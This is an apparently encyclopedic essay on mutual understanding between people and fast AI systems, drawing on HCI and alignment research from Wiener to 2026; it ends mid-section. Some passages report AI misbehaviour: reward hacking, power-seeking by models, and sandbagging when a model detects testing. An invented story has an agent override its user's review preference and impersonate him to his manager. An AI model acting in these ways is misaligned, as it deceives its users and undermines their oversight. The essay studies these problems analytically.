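# Mutual understanding between people and machines that outpace them

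## The goal and how two research fields state it

Mutual understanding between people and machines is a design goal for computer systems that process far more data, far faster, than the people who work with them. It means that person and machine each model the other's goals, knowledge and limits well enough for the task, and can notice and repair errors in those models. Its main purpose is control. People who understand what a machine is doing can direct, correct and stop it, and a machine with a reasonably accurate model of its users is more likely to do what they meant. Researchers who say that a machine "understands" a person mean that it can predict what the person wants, knows and may get wrong, and that it adjusts accordingly; they are making no claim about consciousness.

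Two research fields work on the goal, mostly separately. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use computers and how to design computers that people can use well, treat it as a problem of coordination. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what the people they serve intend, treat it as a problem of supervising systems that may come to outperform their supervisors. Each field has a founding text from the spring of 1960. The fuller statement of the problem is a short article in *Science* by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines.

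### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by disputing the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. People who held this belief concluded that humans could always interfere with a machine, and so saw little danger in automation.

Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs scored each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces won or lost and mobility, then played the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviewed its past games and reset the weights to those that best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had written them, though they remained clumsy in the endgame. Their programmers could not foresee how they would play, despite having built every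 part. Wiener thought the technique itself deprives the designer and operator of an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

Wiener then granted his opponents that people can perhaps, in principle, eventually work out how any machine behaves. But even a machine no more intelligent than its operators may finish its job before anyone understands how it does it, and criticism of its method then comes too late to matter. He concluded that if people are to avert disasters, their understanding of their machines has to develop "pari passu", at an equal pace, with what the machines can do. Otherwise people may act too slowly to control them, like a driver who reaches for the brake when the car is already running into the wall.

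An off switch helps only if a person knows when to press it. People rely on feedback to act, and Wiener used locomotor ataxia to show what happens when that feedback fails. Unlike a paralysed patient, a patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. Similarly, the operator of a fast machine can act but lacks the information he needs to know when. Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

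Wiener used folk tales and ghost stories to illustrate the problem of giving a machine a purpose, because the magic in them grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener expected similar results in the real world wherever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work together and communicate incompletely about the purpose. For example, if a machine learned strategy from war games whose rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, it might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

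If people can follow what a machine is doing and step in, they can start with a rough statement of its purpose and correct it as they go. If the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that they lack the data to intervene, they must have stated its purpose correctly beforehand. Wiener attributed much of the danger to the different time scales on which people and machines operate. He added that any two controllers on very different time scales work together badly, whichever is faster.

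The evidence for this is slight, consisting of one board game, a few analogies and some fables. The reasoning is stronger, partly because it assumes only that the machine is quicker than people and that they cannot undo its actions. The machine need not be cleverer than they are. The reasoning applies less where a machine's actions are easy to reverse, because late understanding is still useful there and the demand for an equal pace is much less urgent.

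### From symbiosis to thought partners

Two months before Wiener's article appeared, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had described the partnership between people and computers mainly as an opportunity. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) compares this partnership to the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to reproduce and feed. Licklider hoped brains and computers would be coupled as tightly.

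He complained that computers came into human thinking too late. A log he kept of his working hours in 1957 showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, calculating. Once he spent several hours making the results of six experiments on speech intelligibility comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that one man's log is thin evidence, but it suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations that no program covered. The computer would do the routine work in between and, in a clearly subordinate role, offer some diagnosis and some judgement of what was relevant.

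Licklider worried about speed for nearly the opposite reason to Wiener. A large computer in 1960 was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so he proposed that many users share it. Sharing solves the cost problem but doesn't help the individual user follow what the machine is doing.

Licklider considered language a more serious obstacle. He observed that instructions to computers specify courses, the exact steps and their order, while instructions to people specify goals and some way to tell when they have been reached. People find it easier to think in goals, and he wanted computers that would accept them. Language models now do roughly that, but Wiener's difficulty remains, because a person who states only a goal does not know what route the machine will take.

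Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded, partly to avoid arguing with artificial intelligence enthusiasts, that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much military problem-solving by themselves before 1980. Licklider took this to leave five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected the years of close cooperation to be brilliant, but his paper has no plan for what people should do afterwards.

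Licklider also assumed that both partners would have the same problem in front of them. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) challenged that assumption. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied people using a large photocopier with a computer-based help system that was supposed to act as an expert on the copier. The system's design rested on the common view that people carry plans in their heads and that a machine understands a person by recognising their plan. Suchman disagreed. She thought that plans are vague, because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which they will have to act, and that people mostly manage by responding to what happens.

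Suchman opened by comparing two kinds of navigator. The European charts a course and spends the voyage keeping to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his objective at any moment, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman argued that people generally act like the Trukese navigator, even when they have a plan.

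The same behaviour may express any number of intentions. People who talk together work out which one is meant by using the situation they both have access to, and by noticing and repairing misunderstandings as they arise. What both parties take to be shared is their common ground, and linguists and psychologists call the work of establishing it grounding. The copier's help system could take very little part in that work. Its users could see what had just happened to their paper, while the system relied on its designers' prior idea of what users would be doing. Suchman described the system's insensitivity to particular circumstances as both a central resource for the designers and a fundamental limitation.

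Her evidence comes from one 1980s photocopier, and a present-day system that converses and takes in images has far more access to its user's situation. Her point still holds, because it doesn't depend on how much data the machine has. A system may have read everything ever written about photocopiers and still lack the one fact that the person standing at the tray can see, and that person can't see what the system has read.

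*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) derives a list of demands on machines from how people cooperate. It identifies four basic requirements for joint activity, in which several people coordinate an extended set of actions. The participants must enter into a "Basic Compact", a mostly tacit agreement to work together and to repair faulty shared assumptions when somebody detects them. They must also be able to predict one another, be able to redirect one another as priorities shift, and maintain common ground. The researchers saw how much effort maintaining common ground takes at an Army exercise. After an important event appeared on the large shared display, the brigade commander called one of his staff to make sure that he had seen it, because the display did not show who had taken in the information.

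The ten challenges apply these requirements to software agents and robots. An agent must enter into the Compact, model what the other participants intend and whether they are in trouble, behave predictably, and accept direction. It must make its own status and intentions obvious and interpret the signals that others give. It must also negotiate goals, plan jointly instead of delivering a finished plan, help manage everyone's attention, and limit the effort that coordination takes. Signalling and monitoring take time and energy, and the partners have to keep doing both for as long as the work goes on.

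Some of these demands conflict. An agent that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder to predict, so the operator may be reluctant to adapt in return. Operators can also lose track of what automation is doing when it is unobtrusive, as some design advice recommended. Pilots using the most automated flight management systems on airliners have wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Automation can also silently compensate for a fault, such as uneven lift from ice on the wings, until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. Klein and colleagues saw little value in the usual remedy, an alarm at a fixed threshold, because such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

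The pilots in these cases lacked an adequate mental model, a working picture of what a system does, what information it has and what it will do next. People often build such a picture of a colleague by asking what they themselves would do in the colleague's place. Klein and colleagues warned that this method seldom works with machines, which is why a machine has to show much more about itself than a human colleague would. They also thought that no automation available or expected at the time could enter fully into a Basic Compact. At best, an agent might some day join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuance. Language models have since overcome much of the problem with literal language, but it is still unclear whether a machine can commit itself to anything, as the Compact requires.

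Twenty years later, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, reduced the requirements to three for "thought partners", systems that think together with people when they plan, learn, deliberate or create. First, the system understands its user, including their goals, plans, false beliefs and limited resources. Second, the user can understand the system, because it acts in ways that are easy to interpret and communicates in ways that people grasp intuitively. Third, both understand the world well enough, and in similar enough terms, to discuss it.

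To meet the condition that it understand its user, a machine needs some theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Collins and colleagues doubt that training on ever more human text will reliably produce this ability. They propose building it in with explicit models that assign probabilities to what a person may believe or want and update them as the person acts. These models should also account for the limits of human memory, time and attention, so that the machine does not mistake a hasty error for a preference.

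One of their examples, WatChat, shows two of the conditions working together. It is a system for programmers whose code has done something they did not expect. WatChat represents possible misconceptions as small programs with bugs, infers which misconception would have led the programmer to expect a different result, and then explains the result in a way that corrects that misconception. It has to model what the programmer believes before it can help them understand the code better.

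Collins and colleagues support the larger proposal with case studies like this one, but not with a trial against systems built in the ordinary way. They acknowledge that some cognitive scientists reject parts of the theory they build on, and that in medicine, one of their four areas of application, they know of no system that meets the conditions yet. They also expect problems if the approach succeeds, because a capable partner encourages overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output or action when it is wrong, and may keep people from developing their own critical judgement. They propose designing the surroundings as well as the machine, for instance by deciding when a person should consult it and by telling people how they have been relying on it. They point out that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses the same danger, since it covers people's awareness of their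 tendency to over-rely on the output of high-risk systems.

In 2020, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and a founding figure in human-computer interaction, objected to this way of speaking. He thinks that people need tools they can control and that building machine teammates is a mistake.

He has a point about the vocabulary, and Collins and colleagues concede much of it. They note that the word "teammate" puts person and machine on an equal footing, and they want a clear line between the two because people readily attribute intentions to a program that presents itself as human. The objection applies less to the practical requirements. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already named two characteristics that designers must build in from the beginning, and any decent tool ought to have both, whatever people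 call it. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability means that they can redirect it fluently when they see a need.

The main disagreement is over whether to build a model of the person into the machine. A hammer doesn't need one, and neither does a program that carries out specified steps. A system that acts on a goal stated in a sentence has to fill in what the sentence left out, so it relies on some model of what its user wants, even if nobody designed one. For these systems, the case for deliberately building a model that people can inspect and correct seems stronger than the case for doing without. A machine that follows explicit steps only needs to be a controllable tool, and calling it a partner confuses matters.

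### Alignment and the supervision of stronger systems

Alignment researchers also trace their problem to Wiener. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) quotes his sentence about making sure of the purpose that people put into a machine. The quotation leaves out, presumably for brevity, the clause that connects purpose with speed. In that clause Wiener gives his reason, which is that the machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to have the data to intervene.

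Deciding what purpose a machine should serve has proved hard by itself. Drawing on work by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, Shen and colleagues list six things a machine might be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences as shown by behaviour, preferences if the person were rational and informed, interests, or values. Each option has problems. Broad instructions are so hard to make precise that the machine will probably optimise a proxy. Intentions can rest on misinformation. People's behaviour reveals preferences for things that harm them. Shen and colleagues choose values, but acknowledge that it is still difficult to say which values and who should choose them.

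How much a machine must know about people depends on whether it follows their instructions, their intentions, or what they would want if better informed. It needs hardly any model of a person to follow an instruction to the letter. It has to infer what the person meant to act on their intention. Acting on what they would want if better informed also requires a model of their errors and some licence to override them, which makes it rather difficult for the person to tell good service from disobedience.

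Developers usually teach a system its goals through examples, rewards or human ratings, and these never capture everything people care about. The system may then satisfy the stated objective in a way nobody intended, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. It may also reach correct decisions for bad reasons. Shen and colleagues note that such cases are hard to detect because people cannot see what goes on inside a neural network.

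All this assumes that people can judge the results. As tasks grow more complicated, checking every intermediate step becomes slow and then infeasible, and human feedback is no longer a reliable guide for training. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors on the task at hand. Researchers try to reduce the time and effort that supervision takes, and to assist the supervisors, often with other AI systems. Wiener's worry about pace thus becomes a question of how much a reviewer can check in a working day, on which there is a growing body of evidence.

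By July 2026, AI developers were using AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work, including safety evaluations. The people in charge may therefore struggle to understand and verify the oversight as well as the systems being overseen.

Shen and colleagues want to broaden the idea of alignment to include the people as well as the AI. They reviewed more than 400 papers from human-computer interaction, natural language processing and machine learning, most of them published between January 2019 and January 2024. They found that much of the research treats alignment as a one-way, static process of defining what humans want and then fitting the machine to it. They object that people want different things from AI, and that what they want changes, partly because they live with AI. An account of alignment that ignores this will become outdated while the system is in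 use.

The proposed alternative, bidirectional alignment, has two halves. Aligning AI to humans covers the conventional work of incorporating human specifications when training, steering and customising AI. Aligning humans to AI covers how people adjust their thinking and behaviour, and aims to help them understand, criticise, collaborate with and adapt to AI. "Humans" includes people who never use a system but are affected by it.

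The name of that human half makes some readers uneasy, with some reason. Helping people understand and criticise a machine gives them more power over it, but helping them adapt may reduce that power if they learn to want whatever the machine provides. The review itself supports this objection by listing adaptation among the reasons why people's preferences are a poor guide to what they want or deserve. If people and their machines come to agree more, the machines may have improved or the people may have given in. Measuring agreement alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the framework also needs a standard for judging whether a change in people was good. Criticism is the part of the human half most worth protecting, because people who can still find fault with a system have not merely adjusted to it.

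Risk management for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and act directly on other software, now includes the demand that people be able to understand them. In May 2026, researchers, developers and officials from several countries met in Singapore to discuss managing agents, and legibility was one of the ten principles that resulted. An agent is legible when its operators, its users and outsiders it affects can get an account of its planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms they can understand. A full log of actions does not meet this standard, because an investigator can use it to reconstruct what an agent did but may still not know why the agent did it.

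To make an agent legible in this sense, the developer has to build explanations that join its plan, actions and compliance with the rules into one account. The organisation that deploys the agent has to decide which consequential decisions it should flag to users as they happen, since nobody can watch every step or approve every action in a long chain. Even then, an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced its decision, so a clear account may be false. A true account may also be more than a person can follow, a limit that the computer scientist Donald Michie called the "human window".

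### Where the fields differ

Klein and colleagues say that agents must conform to the needs of operators, and that operators should not have to adapt to agents. Licklider had expected both sides to adapt. He saw proof of human flexibility in people's adoption of formal languages that translate easily into machine code. Conventional alignment research, like Klein and colleagues, expects the machine to adapt, but it wants the machine's objectives to match human ones, whereas they want to keep the effort of coordination low. Shen and colleagues expect people to do some of the adapting too, and on this they seem to be right. Work on a machine cannot by itself enable a person to judge what it produces, and people have to learn some of that ability. But it matters who has to bear the effort of that learning, because a company that sells an opaque system with a training course is making its customers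 deal with its own design problem.

The fields also count different things as success. Human-computer interaction evaluates the pair or team, which succeeds if the joint work goes better than either party's work alone, without breakdowns and without coordination taking more effort than it saves. Alignment research focuses first on whether the machine's conduct matches what people intend or value, including in situations they did not foresee. Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the other. A team may coordinate well in pursuit of a badly chosen goal, as could happen in Wiener's bottle factory even if its displays were excellent. A machine may also do exactly what people want without their understanding how, which leaves them unprepared if it later does something else. Mutual understanding requires both that the machine behave well and that people understand its behavior, so it is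 a more demanding goal than either field's own and harder to test.

The two fields differ most on whether to assume that the machine will act in good faith. Klein and colleagues describe a Compact that the machine should join, and they ask it to announce when it is unable or unwilling to continue. Collins and colleagues model their partners as cooperative, and they discuss misalignment mainly as a result of the machine's models not being accurate or robust enough. Many alignment researchers do not assume good faith. Shen and colleagues report findings that language models sought money, resources or social influence in text-based social environments. They also report some researchers' concern that more advanced systems may seek power over their surroundings in ways that did not show up during training. Another worry is that a model that can tell it is being tested may understate what it can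 do, and by 2026 this had become a practical obstacle to safety testing.

Wiener saw a reason for caution that did not depend on malice. People want a machine to be intelligent, so that it can help, and subservient, so that it will obey, but he thought it could not be completely both. He compared it to the clever Greek slave in a Roman household, who must often have controlled his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

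These assumptions lead to different designs even when the two fields use the same words. Both want people to be able to stop the machine. Within a team, directability depends largely on a partner that responds. Guidance for AI agents now calls for shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. The two approaches overlap, because Klein and colleagues also described policies that limit what an agent may do whether or not it cooperates. They considered complex agents a formula for disaster when people can neither see how they work nor adequately direct them, and they valued policies partly because changing one can immediately correct a badly performing agent.

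The fields are harder to reconcile on communication. If a machine is cooperative, its reports on its own status and intentions are informative, and more of them is generally better until they overwhelm the user. If its cooperation is in doubt, somebody has to check those reports, and a fast machine leaves little time for that. The machine's model of the person also becomes a concern, because, as Collins and colleagues point out, a model good enough to help people can also be used to mislead, surveil or manipulate them. A system that gets better at predicting its supervisors, while they get no better at predicting it, therefore becomes more useful to them if it is cooperative and more dangerous if it is not, and they are poorly placed to tell which.

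## What would count as mutual understanding

"Mutual awareness" between a person and a machine can mean four things. It can mean that each predicts what the other will do. It can mean that each models the other's goals and knowledge, and so can predict what the other will do in a situation new to both. It can mean that each knows what the other believes about it, as when a user realises that her software has classified her as a beginner. Or it can mean conscious awareness, the kind two people have when their eyes meet.

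Good prediction doesn't require much of a model. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements, while EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air friction. LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right on one test and EQUATION gets 76 per cent, but only EQUATION can answer for a time that is missing from the table. A machine that predicts its user from records of her past behaviour could have the same weakness as LOOK-UP, and nobody would notice until she did something new.

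Chen and colleagues sort accounts of machine understanding by what each equates it with. Ability-based accounts equate it with performance, including on unfamiliar cases. Model-based accounts equate it with something inside the system, such as a representation of how things depend on one another. Some philosophers also require subjective experience, on either account. Researchers can measure performance directly, and they can look for internal models using indirect and sometimes unreliable methods, but they have no widely accepted measure of subjective experience.

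The other kinds of awareness don't depend on whether the machine is conscious, so a researcher can test for them directly. She can compare the machine's predictions with what the user does, and its model of the user's goals with what the user says he wants. She can also ask the machine what the user expects it to do, then ask the user and see whether the answers match.

One objection is that some understanding between people seems to need experience. Perhaps nobody fully understands a grieving person without some sense of what grief is like. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be necessary to build the right model, but that the understanding consists of the model. The objection matters more for a machine therapist than for a machine that sorts files. Chen and colleagues also note that people's sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether they understand, so a user's feeling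 that she understands a machine is weak evidence that she does.

### Orders of belief

Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to "clean up the test folder". The folder contains test scripts, logs from old runs, and large recordings of correct output that the tests use for comparison. She wants only the logs deleted.

What the programmer wants is a fact about her, and the agent's estimate of it is a first-order belief. Suppose the agent takes "clean up" to mean deleting every file that nobody has changed for a month, which includes the recordings. The programmer thinks the agent understood that she meant the logs. Hers is a second-order belief, because it is about the agent's belief. The agent may also hold a third-order belief, an estimate of what she thinks it understood.

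The damage depends on how these beliefs combine. If the agent is wrong about what she wants and she knows it, she corrects the agent and loses a few seconds. If the agent is wrong and she thinks it is right, she loses the recordings. If it is right and she thinks it is wrong, she wastes an afternoon checking its work or does the job herself. The third-order belief is useful when the agent is unsure which files are recordings and which are logs. If it believes she assumes it can tell them apart, it has a reason to warn her that it can't. Otherwise, it may guess.

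Linguists draw a related distinction between non-understanding, which the listener notices immediately, and misunderstanding, which the listener doesn't notice at first. Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Is a Process* that non-understanding usually leaves evidence in the conversation because the listener acts on it at once, while misunderstanding may leave none until later. People tolerate a fair amount of misunderstanding because they generally come to understand each other over a whole conversation, but that tolerance is not reasonable when the task is something like deleting files.

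Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding*, set out what makes a theory of mind mutual. Besides a model of the other party's knowledge and abilities, it has to include three things:

1. the person's understanding of what the agent knows about them;
2. the agent's representation of the person's mental model of the agent;
3. the ability of each party to update its model through interaction with the other.

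In the folder example, the programmer would know that the agent has watched her delete old files freely, and could guess that it might read her instruction broadly. The agent would represent her as believing that it recognises the recordings. When she said "not those", both would revise their understanding of each other as well as the list of files.

Weisz and colleagues at IBM explore the idea in three short stories about imaginary office software. In one, an employee named Kelly asks a personnel chatbot for help with a request about the "First Market Leverage" programme, which Kelly shortens to FML. A chain of bots passes the request along, each with its own model of Kelly and incomplete information from the bot before it. A planning bot treats FML as a kind of leave and approves Kelly for disability leave. A security bot then gives Kelly 30 minutes to leave the building. Kelly expected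 a single personnel service and couldn't tell where one bot's knowledge stopped and the next one's began.

Another story is more troubling because the agent understands the person well. Stuart, a software engineer, asks an agent to finish some code while he sees a doctor. The agent knows that he likes to review its work before using it, that the code is due that day, and that his manager is under pressure. When Stuart is late, it submits the code without him and lets the manager believe that she is talking to Stuart. A better model of Stuart would not have helped, since the agent already knew his preference and acted against it. Stuart was the one who lacked understanding, because he didn't know that the agent would weigh his preference against a deadline. The stories are invented, so they aren't evidence of how often such things happen, but they show that a machine can understand a person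 well without the understanding being mutual.

### Common knowledge and its limit

If second-order beliefs matter and third-order beliefs sometimes do, where should the series stop? Philosophers and computer scientists use the term "common knowledge" for the case where it never stops. A fact is common knowledge between two parties if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In symbols, if *Ep* means "everyone knows *p*", then *p* is common knowledge when *Ep*, *EEp*, *EEEp* and every longer string of this kind are true.

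The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved that two parties cannot attain common knowledge by exchanging messages that may be lost. In the standard illustration, two generals are camped on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together, but either will be destroyed if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn", but he won't attack until he knows that the message arrived. The second general sends a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it arrived.

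More confirmations don't help. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough to make both generals attack, and take the smallest such number. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he will attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message never reaches him, or the sender would attack alone. But then the last message was unnecessary, so this wasn't the smallest number, which is a contradiction. So generals who refuse to risk attacking alone will never attack.

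A computer network seldom loses a message between a programmer and her agent, but the programmer is much more likely to miss one. The agent may report that it plans to delete 340 files, including the recordings, without being able to tell whether she read the report, skimmed it or was away from her desk. For the purposes of the proof, a message she doesn't see is equivalent to a lost one.

### Enough for current purposes

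People still manage to arrange dinners and sell houses. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) explains that they aim for something more modest than common knowledge. They try to reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which is called the grounding criterion. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the criterion requires only belief, which may be false, rather than knowledge.

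On their account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The listener may have failed to notice that anyone spoke, noticed without hearing the words, heard the words without grasping the meaning, or understood. Speakers want positive evidence of understanding and don't assume it when nobody complains. Common forms of evidence are an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn such as an answer to the question, and the listener's continued attention.

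Clark and Brennan argue that some evidence of understanding needs no separate acceptance. Otherwise, conversation would seem to face the same problem as the generals, since "uh huh" is also an utterance and the speaker would have to accept it with another. Someone who answers a question shows that they understood it and also moves the conversation on. Continued attention isn't an utterance, so the speaker doesn't have to accept it with one.

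How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what they are doing. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back more than 70 per cent of the time, because a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless. In Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, a man arranging to meet a friend will want strong evidence that the friend has understood if he hates being stood up in public. The two parties may also set different standards. A father teaching his five-year-old son a game may keep checking long after the boy is satisfied.

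The account reveals a difficulty for agents, because the relevant next turn after "clean up the test folder" is the cleanup itself. In a conversation, a wrong next turn reveals a misunderstanding, which takes a sentence or two to repair. Here, the person discovers the misunderstanding when recordings are missing. If an action is hard to undo, the agent therefore has to establish what the person meant before acting. It could borrow a technique from people who give assembly instructions, who often name a part, wait for "okay", and only then say what to do with it. The agent would name the folder and wait for confirmation, then name the kinds of file it means to delete and wait again.

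This takes effort, and Clark and Brennan argue that people try to keep their joint effort as low as they can. If the folder contains only logs that the programmer could regenerate in a minute, "OK" is enough. The criterion depends on the stakes, which the programmer may know better than the agent does, so she, like the father, may need to be the stricter partner.

Mutual belief alone is not enough for mutual understanding. *Mutual Understanding Between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs* (Celino, Scrocca and Chiatti, 2025) quotes a definition on which people understand each other when their minds "mutually infer they agree". By that definition, the programmer and her agent understand each other perfectly just before the recordings disappear. To understand each other, they also need to be able to notice and repair their errors about each other, and a test should look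 for this ability.

### Probes and teachback

Blaha and colleagues object to tests that anyone can simply pass or fail, because a system may pass one without having the ability it was meant to show. An early self-driving vehicle called ALVINN is a good example. It had learned to judge the curve of the road from the amount of grass visible at the side, and it behaved unexpectedly where there was no grass. Blaha and colleagues therefore treat understanding as a process, which examiners should map with many questions, paying particular attention to where the answers break down. They derive six types of probe from the kinds of information that explanations of AI systems contain. Adapted to the folder, the probes might look like this:

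| Type of probe | Question to the agent | What a good answer could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Does a file's age or type affect whether you delete it? | The programmer cares about what the file is for |
| Relevant distinctions | How old must a file be before you delete it? | The agent applies a 30-day limit consistently, but she never set one |
| Relevant relationships | Do you always keep a file that a test script reads? | A colleague's program outside the folder also reads some files |
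| Counterfactuals | What would you do if these were the only copies? | The agent hasn't checked whether they are |
| Generalisations | What rule covers everything you plan to delete? | "Temporary files" means different things to the two of them |
| Analogical cases | How would you clean up a folder of old drafts? | The agent knows about tidying in general and little about this user |

An examiner would learn much more by asking all six questions than by asking any one of them. But each needs a correct answer to compare with the agent's, and only the programmer can supply the one for "what did she mean?" She may not have decided. If she had forgotten that the recordings were there, she had no intention about them for the agent to get right. Suchman's point that plans are vague applies to instructions too, and in such a case the agent's best answer is to ask her what she wants.

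The probes also test only one party at a time. For example, an examiner can ask the programmer "what will the agent delete if a file is two months old?" to test her mental model of the agent. Blaha and colleagues warn that probes for one kind of understanding may not suit another, and they had not yet turned theirs into experiments.

They also make the stronger claim that natural language is the best and perhaps the only way to probe understanding. In their view, a robot that plays tennis well doesn't understand the game unless it can say something about it, such as why it would lob the ball over a player at the net. They consider a counterexample, software agents that learned to coordinate without language, and reply that those agents had perfect information about one another's states. This explains why people and machines need to communicate, but it doesn't show that talk is the best evidence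 of understanding. For an agent that talks fluently, talk may be among the weaker kinds of evidence. Running the agent on a copy of the folder would reveal the 30-day rule in seconds, whatever the agent had said about it. We would then need to ask it why it acted as it did and what it would do with a different folder.

Gordon Pask, a British cyberneticist, developed a method called teachback, which is more demanding than the repetition that directory enquiries callers use. The learner explains the subject back to the teacher, who questions the explanation until satisfied that the learner has reconstructed the subject and isn't reciting it. An agent that replies "clean up the test folder, understood" shows only that it received the words, while the reply "I'll remove temporary files from earlier runs and keep whatever the tests need" would also show how it interpreted them.

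Even so, the programmer may well say yes to that and lose her recordings, because she and the agent apply the same words to different files. She takes "whatever the tests need" to include the recordings, but the agent has looked only for files that the scripts mention by name, so it leaves them out. Teachback catches such a difference only if the explanation is specific enough to reveal it. A list of file names would work better than a polished summary, provided that she reads it. Teachback by the agent also tests only the agent's grasp of the task. To test hers, she would have to explain, to the agent or to a colleague, what the agent is about to do and why. Organisations that want to know whether their staff understand AI-assisted work can include such explanations in a comprehension audit, an independent examination of the people responsible for the work.

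Neither method shows whether the agent keeps track of what it shares with the programmer. If it spares the recordings, it may be relying on common ground, or it may just have the right information. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, an article in *Discourse Processes*, recommends telling these apart by keeping the information the same and varying only whether it is shared. The folder task could do this with two versions. In both, the agent has read a note that the recordings exist and take a week to remake. In the first version, the programmer herself wrote the note to the agent, while in the second, the agent found it in a file she has never opened. An agent that tracks common ground should tell her about the recordings in the second version but needn't in the first. An agent that does the same in both is probably using the information without regard to who knows it.

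### Testing the pair

Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* that most tests of machines' theory of mind measure the wrong thing. These tests usually come from child psychology. In one example, the machine reads a story in which somebody moves an object while another character is out of the room, and must say where that character will look for it. Yin and colleagues draw on a critique by Wang and others, who found that 75.5 per cent of the measures deal only with beliefs and leave out emotions, desires and intentions. They also argue that the tests may not measure the ability they are named after, and that they test the machine as a reader of fixed stories, although the ability matters in live exchanges it takes part in.

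Yin and colleagues have two complaints, and the stronger one does not depend on the other. The weaker complaint is that language models only reproduce patterns from human text and lack the embodied experience on which human understanding rests. This is partly about conscious experience, which no behavioral test will settle, and partly based on the failures of models that are already old. The stronger complaint is that even a high score from testing a machine alone is a poor guide to what happens when a person works with it. Language models can do well on questions about a character's beliefs and much worse at predicting what the character will do. Yin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an AI's theory of mind made no significant difference to how well its team performed. They want researchers to study how person and machine adapt to each other while working on a real project,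 and to stop trying to raise the scores.

Blaha and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from research on people. They cite studies in which adults who were able to work out what others were thinking rarely did so in everyday life. If people can have this ability without using it, testing for it can't establish that two partners share an understanding.

The case for testing the pair is convincing, but researchers should keep the separate tests too. A joint result doesn't show whose model was wrong, which an engineer needs to know to fix the problem. A pair can also do well without the person understanding the machine. Chen and colleagues allow that a person and an AI system may form a single "distributed system" that understands something neither understands alone. That may be enough for solving logic problems, but supervision requires the person to understand the machine. Suppose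 researchers gave the programmer and her agent 100 folders and counted how many ended up as she wanted. If the agent guessed well, the pair would score very well even if she had no idea what it was deleting.

To test whether the programmer and the agent understand each other, a researcher would have to set up a misunderstanding. The researcher could add a file to the folder that looks like rubbish but that the programmer needs, and word the instructions so that the agent is likely to misread them. It would then be useful to measure whether either of them noticed the misunderstanding before the agent deleted the file, how long that took, and whether they handled the next folder differently.

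## How a machine forms a model of a person

A machine cannot observe what a person wants. It can observe what she does and says, and it has to work back from that to a goal. The standard method is Bayesian inference. The machine starts with a prior, the probability of each goal before she acts. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that she would act as she did if she had that goal. It multiplies the two for each goal and scales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after the action:

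*P*(goal | action) ∝ *P*(action | goal) × *P*(goal)

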